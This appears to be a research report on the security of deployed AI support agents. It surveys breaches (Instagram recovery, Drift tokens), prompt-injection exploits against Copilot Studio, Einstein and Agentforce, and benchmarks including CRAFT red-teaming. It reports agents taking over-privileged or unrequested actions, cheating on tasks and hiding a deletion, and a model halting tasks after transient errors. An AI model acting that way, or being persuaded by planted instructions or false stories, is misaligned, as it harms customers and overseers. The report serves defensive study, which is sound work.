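Most of the evidence suggests that two-factor login stopped the attack. Meta said in its letter that an intruder could log in only if the owner had not turned it on. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that attackers could request resets on protected accounts but could not take them over. Krebs found that the hackers who released the video said the same, even though they had reason to exaggerate what their method could do.

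This conflicts with a claim by Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee. According to Android Authority, Wong said that attackers had taken a secondary account with a four-letter username even though it had two-factor login. Wong knows Instagram's software unusually well, so her claim deserves some weight. But it concerns one account, and the thief may have used a different method. If the hackers could generally bypass two-factor login, they would probably have said so in their advertising.

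Two-factor login provides the clearest evidence in this case for checks outside the model. The assistant had already done what the thief wanted, but separate software still required a code that the thief did not have. This protected only owners who had turned on two-factor login, and it depended on the support tool being unable to turn it off. A company that lets its agent remove two-factor login for customers who have lost their phones loses this protection unless it guards that action separately.

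### Prompt injection or a missing comparison

Experts told Reuters that the attack was a prompt injection, in which attackers persuaded a chatbot to reset credentials without independent proof of identity. Engin Kirda, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said that scammers who used to target people were now targeting agents. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs, compared chatbots with human support staff, whom callers can also talk into giving access to someone else's account.

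In its letter, Meta gives a different explanation. It says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate part of the software. That code should have compared the email address in the request with the one on file and rejected a mismatch, but it sent the reset link anyway.

Meta could examine its own code and records, which the outside experts could not. Reuters published their comments two days before the date of Meta's letter, and the company had declined to share details. But Meta also had an interest in finding an ordinary bug. It had pledged up to $145 billion for AI infrastructure, and a bug is easier to explain to investors than a weakness in language models that nobody knows how to remove. Its letter is a lawyer's summary and includes no code or logs that an outsider could check.

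The attackers' wording gives Meta's version some support. In the video Koebler describes, the attacker's message begins "Just link my new email address" and ends with a thank-you. It does not impersonate the security team or tell the model to ignore its rules. An honest customer who had lost access to an old mailbox could have typed the same thing, so even a model that resisted every known form of prompt injection could not have detected the theft from the text alone. It would have needed other information, such as the address on file. The software developer Willison (2026) thought the episode hardly qualified as prompt injection, and blamed Meta for connecting a chatbot that could "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process".

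The explanations also overlap. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls", which could describe either a broken address check or a chatbot that was too easily manipulated. They differ on whether Meta had left the model to decide if users were who they claimed to be. Records of the conversations would help settle this. If the assistant often refused at first and attackers had to reword their requests, its judgment was part of the defense, but if it passed along every address it received, Meta was probably relying on the software behind it.

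### What each explanation would mean for support agents

If Meta did leave the decision to the model, the breach is direct evidence against trusting that model with account recovery, because it accepted requests from strangers with nothing to support them, perhaps thousands of times. Someone who believes that agents can earn broad permissions could still reply that Meta gave them to a poor model too early, and that a better model might pass a stricter trial.

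If Meta's letter is right, the tool became a confused deputy through a fault in conventional software. The case is then weak evidence about whether a model's judgment can be trusted, because the system did not rely on the model's judgment. A simple web form connected to the same faulty code would have given away the same accounts. The breach instead shows what happens when a check outside the model is missing, and that a company can believe it has such a check when it does not. A single test before launch, requesting a reset to an unfamiliar address, might have revealed the fault.

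Under both explanations, the damage came from the tool's ability to send a working reset link for someone else's account to any email address. If it could have sent links only to addresses already on file, a thief who completely persuaded the model would still have received nothing, and the owner would have found an unwanted email.

Task-scoped permissions would have helped much less, because each takeover looked like a normal recovery request and would have given the tool the same power again.

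The breach shows that this failure can happen and that a company with Meta's resources can miss it for six weeks, but not how common such failures are. Journalists report on an agent that gives away the White House's old account and have no reason to report on one that restores accounts correctly all year. Kirda told Reuters that the problem was not specific to Meta, but that claim needs evidence from other companies' agents.

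### Meta's remedy and the aftermath

Meta promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool, so that the software would compare any email address with existing account information before starting a reset. It also began reviewing similar recovery systems across its platforms. Both measures concern conventional software. The letter doesn't mention retraining the model or changing its instructions, which is consistent with Meta's explanation of the cause.

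The promised check against the address on file may leave a gap. The letter describes a reset link going to an unfamiliar address, but the videos show the assistant first agreeing to link a new address to the account. If the tool could really add addresses, an attacker could add one and then pass the check, so Meta would have to guard address changes as strictly as resets. If the tool can no longer accept any new address, it can't help people who have lost access to their old mailbox.

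Some of the harm cannot be undone. An intruder could have read private messages, dates of birth and contact details, and reached linked accounts. Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what information, if any, the intruders had accessed. Its filing in Maine lists June 19 as the date for notifying users, almost three weeks after discovery, and shows that it offered no identity theft protection. Wong told Reuters that reinstating an account took only five to ten minutes, but other victims told Koebler that they had no way to reach a person. Meta's shares fell more than 5% after the news.

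It is unclear whether the recovery tool has returned. The June letter set no date for a relaunch. Meta's customer support page advertises help with regaining an account but doesn't show which system provides it or what checks that system now makes. In August, Meta (2026) extended a different AI assistant to outside developers who build on its platforms. In the company's examples, that assistant explains how to verify a business or request a permission, which is much less dangerous than giving someone control of an account.

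There is no clear sign yet of enforcement action or a lawsuit over the breach. The documents in Nebraska and Maine are Meta's own disclosures and contain no state findings. The class action over Meta's treatment of hacked users began about a year and a half before the attacks. So far, the only detailed public explanation of what went wrong comes from Meta, which is responsible for the tool.

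## Other breaches and field tests of deployed support agents

Other deployed agents besides Instagram's recovery tool have also failed. In 2025, criminals stole data from hundreds of companies through the companies' connections to a single chat agent. Security researchers have since shown how several other agents could leak data or act for the wrong person.

These failures have four causes, and some cases combine two of them. Someone may persuade the model to misuse its tools. The company may not properly check who is asking. An attacker may steal a credential that the agent holds all the time. Or the agent's account may have more access than its job requires, which makes any other failure worse. A more trustworthy model directly addresses only the first cause.

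### The Drift token theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk with visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, connects it to a company's other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. The company approves the connection once, and Drift then holds an OAuth token, a string of characters that proves the approval to Salesforce. Unless the company adds further conditions, anyone with a copy of the string can use it.

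In August 2025, thieves took these tokens from Drift and used them to copy data from its customers' Salesforce systems. Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the campaign from August 8 to at least August 18. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potential victims. These included the security companies Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud and Tanium, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise*.

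The thieves searched support cases, customer accounts, user lists and sales deals. Larsen and colleagues judge that the thieves mainly wanted credentials, such as passwords and cloud service keys, that would let them break into other systems. Some of the stolen tokens gave access to email accounts. Google found that the thieves had used these to get into a very small number of accounts, all of which companies had deliberately connected to Drift. The software company Elastic reported that its Salesforce records were unaffected but that the breach had exposed one of its email accounts.

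According to a timeline published by Cloudflare (2025), which runs network services for websites, an intruder entered its Salesforce system on August 12 and two days later spent hours studying how its support team worked. On August 17, the intruder copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send passwords or keys, but some paste them into messages when they need help. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 keys to its services. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of them. Salesloft had cancelled Drift's Salesforce connections on August 20, but Cloudflare heard about the theft only on August 23.

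In a statement covered in CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, Salesloft traced the theft to intruders who had entered its account on GitHub, a code storage site, as early as March. They later got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens. Salesloft did not explain at the time how they had entered either system. The intruders did not need to send Drift a message or deceive its model, so even a model that could not be deceived would not have prevented the theft.

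A standing privilege carries a risk independent of its holder's judgment, because the credential behind it has to be stored somewhere. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved app, although the safety of their Salesforce data depended on the security of Salesloft's cloud.

Cloudflare responded partly by replacing the secrets for its outside connections every week. This would probably not have prevented Cloudflare's data loss, because the intruder took only five days from first entry to final export, and anyone who could still read Drift's storage could have taken the new token too. Narrower permissions would have helped more. A website chat agent may need to open a case for the visitor it is talking to, but it probably does not need to export every case in the system.

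### A stolen token that failed

Okta, which sells software for managing logins, also used Drift. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes attempts to use a stolen Drift token on the company's Salesforce system. The attempts failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

Okta's experience is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in this episode, because the thieves used the same kind of token from the same agent as elsewhere, and one restriction changed the result. But Okta is only one company, and it sells access controls. The restriction also limits where a token works, not what it can do, so it might not have stopped thieves who sent their requests from Drift's own servers. Okta also recommends tying each token cryptographically to the program that requested it, which makes a copy useless on another machine. It says many software providers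 don't support address restrictions.

Thieves have since repeated the method. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that they began stealing tokens in late October 2025 from Gainsight, whose software helps companies manage customer relationships. The thefts exposed more than 200 organizations, but Okta's restrictions protected Okta again. In June 2026, thieves breached Klue, a market intelligence service. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that Klue noticed the intrusion on June 12, and *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five cybersecurity firms confirmed it had affected them. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes all three thefts to one criminal group. Neither Gainsight nor Klue is a support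 agent, so the Drift theft would probably have been just as damaging if Drift had contained no AI.

### Agents that researchers persuaded

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, ran the clearest test of a persuadable support agent. Microsoft had published a video of a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. The agent read incoming email, looked up missing customer details and forwarded the request to the right employee. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how Zenity built a replica, connected it to Salesforce and sent it emails containing planted instructions.

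Zenity's replica of McKinsey's agent first emailed the tester a file of about ten rows showing which employees looked after which customers. It then sent dozens of full customer records, as many as would fit in one message, and no employee had to approve anything. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) notes that Zenity used a Salesforce test environment, so no real customer's data leaked. The test shows that an agent of this design could fail, but not whether McKinsey's own agent had extra protections.

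Zenity reported the problem in February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix in April and paid an $8,000 reward. Zenity concluded from its own tests that the fix mainly filters out malicious wording before it reaches the model. Sharbat argues that other wording will get through. This is plausible because an instruction can be phrased in many ways, but he doesn't demonstrate a successful attack on the repaired product.

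At a security conference that August, Sharbat said that such agents often have filters on what comes in and what goes out, but none between the model and its tools. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) reported that his colleague Michael Bargury advised companies to rely on "hard boundaries", limits that the agent cannot cross whatever it reads. Because the replica had to forward requests to employees, ordinary software could have set such a limit by blocking email to any address outside the company. The model might still have followed the planted instructions, but the records would not have reached the attacker.

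The same team tested Einstein, Salesforce's AI assistant for its customers' employees. According to *Pwn the Enterprise*, Zenity's summary of the conference talk, an outside attacker could plant text through a public support form. When an employee later asked Einstein about open cases, the text led it to replace every contact's email address with one the attacker controlled. The flaw affected only companies that had turned on a particular optional action. Salesforce replied that it already knew of the problem and was working on a fix.

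Restricting Einstein to the employee's own permissions might not have helped, since the employee may well have been allowed to edit contacts. Limiting each request to one contact would have confined the damage to one person instead of a whole customer list.

Salesforce's Agentforce has had two similar flaws, both involving a public form that potential customers use to send in their details. *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the security firm Noma Labs found the first, which was rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. It affected only companies that had turned the form on. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce responded by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses, so that an agent that had followed planted instructions could not send data anywhere else.

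A year later, Zenity found a way around that list. In the attack, named SalesBleed, a hidden instruction in the form made an agent look up company names and deal sizes and send them out. The attacker needed no login, and no employee had to click on anything. Zenity reported the flaw in June 2026 and Salesforce fixed it on August 18, according to *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026). Security theory recommends outside checks like the address list, but this one could be bypassed. The agent's search tool could also reach far more data, including customer accounts and contacts. An agent that could open only the record it was working on would have had much less to leak.

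### Identity checks that admitted the wrong person

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, spent a few weekends looking for flaws in AI customer service agents. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), an account of his talk at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, reports that he earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws to them.

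Many of the flaws were in the software around the model. Some agents accepted the sender's name on an email as proof of identity, which a sender can forge. One agent asked for an emailed code and limited the number of guesses, but a counting fault allowed more than the limit. An automated phone line asked for the last four digits of a caller's social security number, and the researchers took over an account by guessing them. In another case, the attacker proved his own identity and still received someone else's data, because two programs interpreted the same email address differently.

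A better model would have helped little with these. If the software identifies the customer as Ana, the model has no reason to refuse Ana's request. A customer-bound permission would have kept the impostor out of other customers' accounts, but it would still have opened Ana's account to anyone who passed the check as Ana. Preventing the theft requires a stronger identity check or an agent that cannot perform the riskiest actions.

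Some of De Ceukelaire's other findings did depend on the model. In one example, an agent mistook text written by the attacker for a record of an employee's earlier approval and paid a $4,200 refund. Software that checked the company's own records would have found no such approval.

A flaw in ServiceNow, whose software many companies use for internal help desks, combined a weak identity check with an overly powerful agent. In October 2025, the security company AppOmni found that an outsider who knew an employee's email address could act as that employee, even if that employee was an administrator. ServiceNow had put the same secret in every customer's system and required only an email address to establish a user's identity.

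AppOmni considered the risk from the identity flaw alone "relatively minimal". The risk became critical because ServiceNow supplied a ready-made agent that could create records anywhere in the system, including new administrator accounts. The agent followed requests that appeared to come from an administrator. ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week and removed the agent, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. GCVE, a public catalogue of software flaws, files the case under unnecessary privileges rather than faulty authentication.

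### Accounts that reached too far

Beede's poster *Confused Deputies in Slack*, also presented at DEF CON 34, describes a month-long test of two agents that employees used through the workplace messaging program Slack. One helped with IT and security, and the other helped with software development. Because both were in everyday use, the test is better evidence about real deployments than a test on a replica.

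The agents carried out requests through service accounts that had more access than the employees who made the requests. That made them confused deputies, like Hardy's compiler. When several people wrote in one conversation, an agent revealed other employees' email and video meeting data. Planted instructions led an agent to disclose part of a service account's credentials, and one agent posted a convincing phishing message to a channel the whole staff could read.

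The agents could instead have used the permissions of the employee who was asking. A support agent has no employee's permissions to use, so the closest substitute is a permission limited to the customer it is serving. The company also has to keep each customer's data out of other customers' conversations.

Beede also found that access to GitHub continued after someone had explicitly disconnected it. Task-scoped permissions protect a company only if withdrawing them works, so a company that grants an agent temporary access should check that the access has ended once the time is up.

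In separate work on ServiceNow, AppOmni found that planted text could make one agent get others to take unauthorized actions. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes the risk as a weak agent recruiting a more powerful one, and traces it to ServiceNow's default settings. This is an example, in a commercial product, of the danger described in Parisel's theory of connected agents.

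### Which remedy would have worked

The table compares two remedies. A "better model" here means one that never follows planted instructions. A "narrower permission" means any limit that ordinary software enforces on where a credential works, which records the agent can reach, or what it can do to those records.

| Case | Main cause | Would a better model have prevented it? | Would a narrower permission have prevented it? |
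|---|---|---|---|
| Drift tokens | Stolen standing credential | No | Yes at Okta; elsewhere, less reach would have reduced the loss |
| Copilot Studio replica | Persuaded model | Yes | Yes, if it could email only employees |
| Einstein and contact addresses | Persuaded model | Yes | Mostly, with a limit of one contact per request |
| Agentforce forms (ForcedLeak, SalesBleed) | Persuaded model | Yes | Mostly, with access only to the record in hand |
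| False identities in De Ceukelaire's tests | Weak identity check | No | Only by removing risky actions; customer-bound access limits the harm to one account |
| Forged approval in De Ceukelaire's tests | Persuaded model | Yes | Yes, if refunds required a recorded approval |
| ServiceNow impersonation | Weak identity check, excessive reach | No | Mostly, without the agent that could create any record |
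| ServiceNow agents enlisting others | Persuaded model, excessive reach | Yes | Yes, if weak agents could not call powerful ones |
| Slack agents | Excessive reach | In part | Mostly, with the employee's own permissions |
| Instagram account recovery | Weak identity check | Disputed | Yes, if reset links went only to addresses on file |

A better model would have prevented about half of these cases. Narrower permissions would have prevented or reduced the harm in all of them, though they would have helped least when someone passed an identity check as another person. The advantage of narrower permissions over a better model is larger in the cases with known victims. Only the Drift and Instagram breaches are known to have harmed real customers, and the model played no part in the Drift breach. Researchers carried out all five attacks that the table attributes to a persuaded model.

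The comparison favors narrower permissions because its restrictions were chosen with the attacks already known, while a company has to choose its restrictions beforehand. Salesforce chose one after ForcedLeak, and it failed within a year. The table also omits the drawbacks of each restriction. A refund agent that always needs a recorded approval is safer, but honest customers may have to wait over the weekend for an employee to approve their refunds.

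### What the published cases leave out

All these cases became public because something went wrong. Bug bounties reward people for finding flaws, and a researcher who fails to deceive an agent has little to present at a conference. Zenity, AppOmni and Okta also sell protection against the problems they describe, so they had no commercial reason to look for agents that worked safely. Their findings can still be accurate, and Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow all fixed flaws that outsiders had reported.

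These findings don't establish a failure rate because they don't include the number of agents that resisted. De Ceukelaire's $50,000 might have come from flaws in 15 of 20 agents or 15 of 500, and Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't say how many he tried. Zenity found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents that anyone on the internet could reach. Mitchell reports Zenity's warning that all of them remained open to similar attacks, but *Pwn the Enterprise* gives only the number Zenity found, not how many it tested.

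Some failures probably go unpublished too. Companies often have a legal duty to report stolen personal data, but a shop that pays a thief a $40 refund can absorb the loss. It may never notice, because a refund that someone talked the agent into paying can look like any other in the records. The published cases may therefore exaggerate how often agents leak whole databases and understate how often they lose small sums.

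The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The Copilot Studio test dates from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. SalesBleed is more informative about recent products because planted instructions still worked on Agentforce in the summer of 2026.

Almost no company reports how many requests its agent handled safely, or how many attacks it withstood. A study could fill this gap by choosing 200 deployed agents at random, attacking each in the same way with its owner's consent, and publishing every result.

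## Experiments with honest customers

Researchers can measure how often an agent fails, which published breaches don't show, by giving it a fixed set of requests and counting how many it handles correctly. The simplest of these experiments have only honest customers and no attacker. They measure how often the agent breaks company policy or uses more access than it needs.

### A simulated customer and a database

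The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench. Sierra, a company that builds support agents, launched it in June 2024 with two settings, an online shop and an airline. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools that read and change a database. A second language model plays the customer and follows private instructions, such as to cancel one flight and book another. When the conversation ends, ordinary software compares the database with the one that correct handling would have produced.

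Suppose the policy forbids cancelling a certain kind of ticket and the customer insists. The agent passes the task if it refuses and leaves the database unchanged, and fails if it gives in and cancels the ticket. The database comparison detects wrong changes but not wrong disclosures, because reading out another passenger's address doesn't change the database.

Two larger versions followed, τ²-Bench in June 2025 and τ³-Bench in March 2026, according to Barres, one of the researchers involved. The first added telephone support problems in which the customer also has to take steps. The second added spoken conversations and a banking setting, according to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*.

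The bank is the hardest setting for text agents. In Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, the agent has to search 698 internal documents for the rules that apply. An average task draws on about 19 of them and takes between nine and ten tool calls. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. The policies for the two requests interact, so the agent has to handle them in the right order, and it must later refuse a claim that contradicts the policy.

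### Recent scores

Leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, shop and telecom tasks. On the banking tasks, the best model in March 2026, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5%. When Sierra gave agents the right documents, the best result was still only about 40%, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the test, Qwen3.8 Max led in December 2026 with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The best score has roughly doubled in nine months, though the two testers may have set up the search tools differently.

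In the March tests, voice agents dealing with background noise and interruptions completed 26% to 38% of tasks, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before answering. Identity checks were the main obstacle. If the agent misheard one letter of a name or email address, an honest caller could not get any further.

### Errors in the answer keys

Some recorded failures were caused by errors in the tests. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a university leaderboard, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults. The companion page, Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives examples. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights against the policy, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. Others contained the wrong passenger details, and some tasks involved dates that had already passed.

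The highest accuracy was 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 sound ones, so the faulty tasks made agents look considerably worse than they were. The 83.1% could be an overestimate, though, because reviewers have more reason to examine tasks that agents keep failing than tasks they pass, and may have missed faulty tasks that agents pass for the wrong reason.

Sierra has since corrected many tasks, with help from an audit by Amazon and contributions from Anthropic. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a newer test that adds customers with realistic emotions in ten settings, reports that 101 of its 580 tasks also needed correction before they could be included. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* records that Princeton removed one agent's airline results in December 2025 because the agent's demonstration file contained examples from the test.

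These errors limit how much a high score can prove. If 2% of the test's own answers are wrong, the test can't distinguish an agent that fails 2% of the time from one that never fails. A company deciding whether an agent may reset passwords needs to detect failure rates far below 2%.

### Whether an agent succeeds every time

A language model's output varies, so an agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time. For this reason, τ-bench introduced a stricter measure, pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed. Pass^1 is the ordinary average score.

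Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time on every task and each run is independent. The chance of eight successes in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If eight customers bring the same request, the agent has roughly a one in three chance of mishandling at least one of them.

To estimate pass^*k*, researchers run each task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the successes, *c*. The estimate for that task is

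C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. It gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. The researchers then average it over the tasks. With six successes in eight runs and *k* = 4, the estimate is 15/70, or 21%. Raising the observed success rate of 6/8 to the fourth power would give 32%, and this shortcut comes out too high on average.

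Failures tend to cluster in particular tasks. If all the banking tasks had been equally hard for GPT-5.2, its pass^1 of 25.5% would imply a pass^4 of 0.4%, but Sierra measured 9.3%. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives 2%, but the measured figure was 20.6%. A company can therefore find out which kinds of request its agent gets right every time and send the rest to staff.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

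Neither measure distinguishes between kinds of failure. An agent fails the task whether it needlessly passes a request to an employee or changes the wrong account.

An agent's average score is a reasonable guide for small refunds, because the company can set an occasional $40 loss against the staff time it saves. That reasoning doesn't apply to password resets, because correct resets don't compensate a customer who loses an account. An agent that handles 1,000 resets a week and gives away an account in 0.1% of them has an average score of 99.9%, yet about one customer a week loses an account.

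*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures violations separately from success. The researchers record how often an agent breaks a constraint, such as a ban on exposing personal data, and how severe the violations are on a scale up to 1. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. They leave this score out of an agent's overall reliability rating because averaging could hide rare catastrophic failures.

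In Princeton's results for the 26 sound airline tasks, the most accurate agent avoided violations 98% of the time, and its violations had an average severity of 0.5, which gives it a safety score of 0.99. Even that score can look reassuring even though 10,000 conversations at the same rate would include 200 violations. The least compliant of the 13 agents broke a constraint about a third of the time. These rates are rough, since a language model judged what counted as a violation and 26 tasks are too few to measure a 2% rate precisely.

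Errors matter most when the agent changes something. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that each additional error of this kind cut the odds of completing a task by up to 92% for the airline and 96% for the shop. In the worst airline case, one such error would lower an 80% chance of success (odds of 4 to 1) to about 24%. This partly reflects the scoring, which checks for wrong changes to the database, but it also suggests that agents seldom repair a wrong change before the conversation ends.

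The company may not notice the error either. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes agents that break policy while appearing to complete the task, for example by acting on an unverified claim. This can happen when a tool carries out any correctly written request, whether or not the policy allows it.

### More power than the task needs

Agents also do things that nobody requested. Sierra found that many models completed a banking task correctly and then took an extra step without the customer's permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. Rabanser and colleagues cite a more serious case outside customer support: a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

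*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents choose more powerful tools than they need. Each of the 544 scenarios offers six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three are ordinary, and the other three have broader access or bypass safeguards. The researchers made the ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection, to see how the agent would react.

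In one scenario, an agent must record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which validates and logs the change, or write directly to the employee database and skip both steps. The personnel system is briefly unavailable, but a second attempt would work.

In more than 30% of scenarios, six of the 11 models used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%. Errors made models more likely to do this. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. A shop's AI agent could misuse an administrator's tool because a server had been down for a few seconds.

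*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in October on eight models. It also tried labelling each tool with its privilege level and instructing the agent to use the least powerful one that would work. The table gives the results for the five larger models. The middle column includes agents that tried every ordinary tool once and then switched to a more privileged one, which was still unnecessary because a second attempt would have succeeded.

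| Model | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Same, with labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 39.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well partly because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. This protects the account but leaves the customer without help, and the model completed only about 20% of the tasks. For most of the other models, labels and instructions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels and instructions only as an addition to limits enforced outside the model.

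These rates probably overstate how often this would happen in normal use, because every ordinary tool in the experiment failed on its first use. When nothing failed, two small models that had used a powerful tool in 70% and 88% of scenarios used one in only 8% and 6%. The five larger models are also no longer the newest. But an agent can make this mistake only if the company gives it the powerful tool, and a shop whose agent changes one email address at a time has no reason to give it a tool that can rewrite the whole customer database.

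### Cheating on ordinary tasks

More recent evidence comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the software that scores them or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

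GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. The choice of model clearly matters, but a low average can conceal a high rate in one scenario. Each figure is a mean over 25 scenarios, so an agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%. That agent would still be a serious problem for a company whose work resembled that scenario.

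Knowing the rules does not always stop an agent from breaking them. All the leading models that Britain's AI Security Institute examined in its cybersecurity tests attempted prohibited actions without being prompted to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. The rates may differ in customer support, because a refund request has little in common with a hacking exercise, but a support agent's written policy depends on the same willingness to follow rules.

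It is uncertain how well behavior in one setting predicts behavior in another. The view that Cawley (2026) reports in the title *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* seems plausible, but Yang and colleagues found that good behavior did not always carry over. When they trained a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of choosing needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A company should therefore test the particular behavior it is worried about, using its own policy and tools.

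### Routine work and fraud

Good agents can follow a written policy through most common requests, and repeated runs can show which requests they handle consistently. These experiments therefore support the idea of earned trust for routine work, such as moving bookings or paying small refunds, where the company can absorb or correct an occasional mistake.

Experiments with honest customers provide little evidence about fraud, because a thief can search for requests that make the agent fail. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate attacks from their reliability measures.

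Another problem is that the answer key is correct only if customers are who they claim to be. Suppose the correct result of a task is a new email address on Ana's account. An agent passes if it asks for her date of birth, gets the right answer and changes the address. It would do the same for a thief who knew her date of birth, and Ana would lose her account. To detect that failure, researchers need simulated customers who lie about who they are. DUMA-Bench extends this line of tests to deceptive customers.

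## Experiments with deceptive customers and planted instructions

Since 2025, researchers have built tests in which the simulated customer lies or someone plants instructions in the text the agent reads. They report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

### Customers who know the rules

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) replaced τ-bench's honest customers with an attacker called CRAFT, which consists of several language models with separate jobs. One reads the company's policy and picks out the rules that block a request. Another invents a false situation in which those rules would allow it, and a third lists true facts that the customer should avoid mentioning. The last one talks to the agent. For example, a passenger whose ticket the airline won't cancel might claim to have bought insurance and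 say nothing about the type of fare.

The researchers also had to change the scoring, because τ-bench may count a task as failed when a confused agent cancels nothing, even though the attacker has failed too. They kept only the 20 airline tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent did the forbidden thing.

With GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, CRAFT succeeded in 70.0% of attempts, compared with 42.5% for a simulated customer who made the same requests without a plan. Emotional pressure succeeded in 50.0% of attempts. A well-known text for getting models to drop their rules succeeded in 35.0%, less often than the unplanned requests. When the researchers removed the component that invents false situations, CRAFT's success rate fell to 46.6%, so most of its advantage over the unplanned requests came from those false situations.

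Their shop test is closer to the question of account privileges. They required the agent to authenticate the customer before any sensitive action, gave it a tool for doing so, and had CRAFT try to make it act without authenticating. In a single attempt, CRAFT succeeded 2.5% of the time against GPT-4o and 31.7% of the time against Qwen2.5 70B, the weakest of five models.

A thief can come back, so the researchers ran each scenario four times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This measure, pass@*k*, is easily confused with pass^*k*, the chance that an agent gets every run right. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, the estimate is

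1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If one of four attempts succeeds, pass@1 is 25%, pass@2 is 50% and pass@4 is 100%. In the shop test, four attempts raised the rates to 6.7% for GPT-4o and 46.7% for Qwen2.5 70B.

"Authenticate first" is a very simple rule. CRAFT could get around it only because the researchers left the check to the agent instead of building it into the shop's tools.

Nakash and colleagues also tried to strengthen the agents with better instructions. Telling an agent that the policy takes priority over the customer helped little. Repeating the relevant rules before every reply worked best, but CRAFT still succeeded in more than 80% of scenarios on average when given four attempts.

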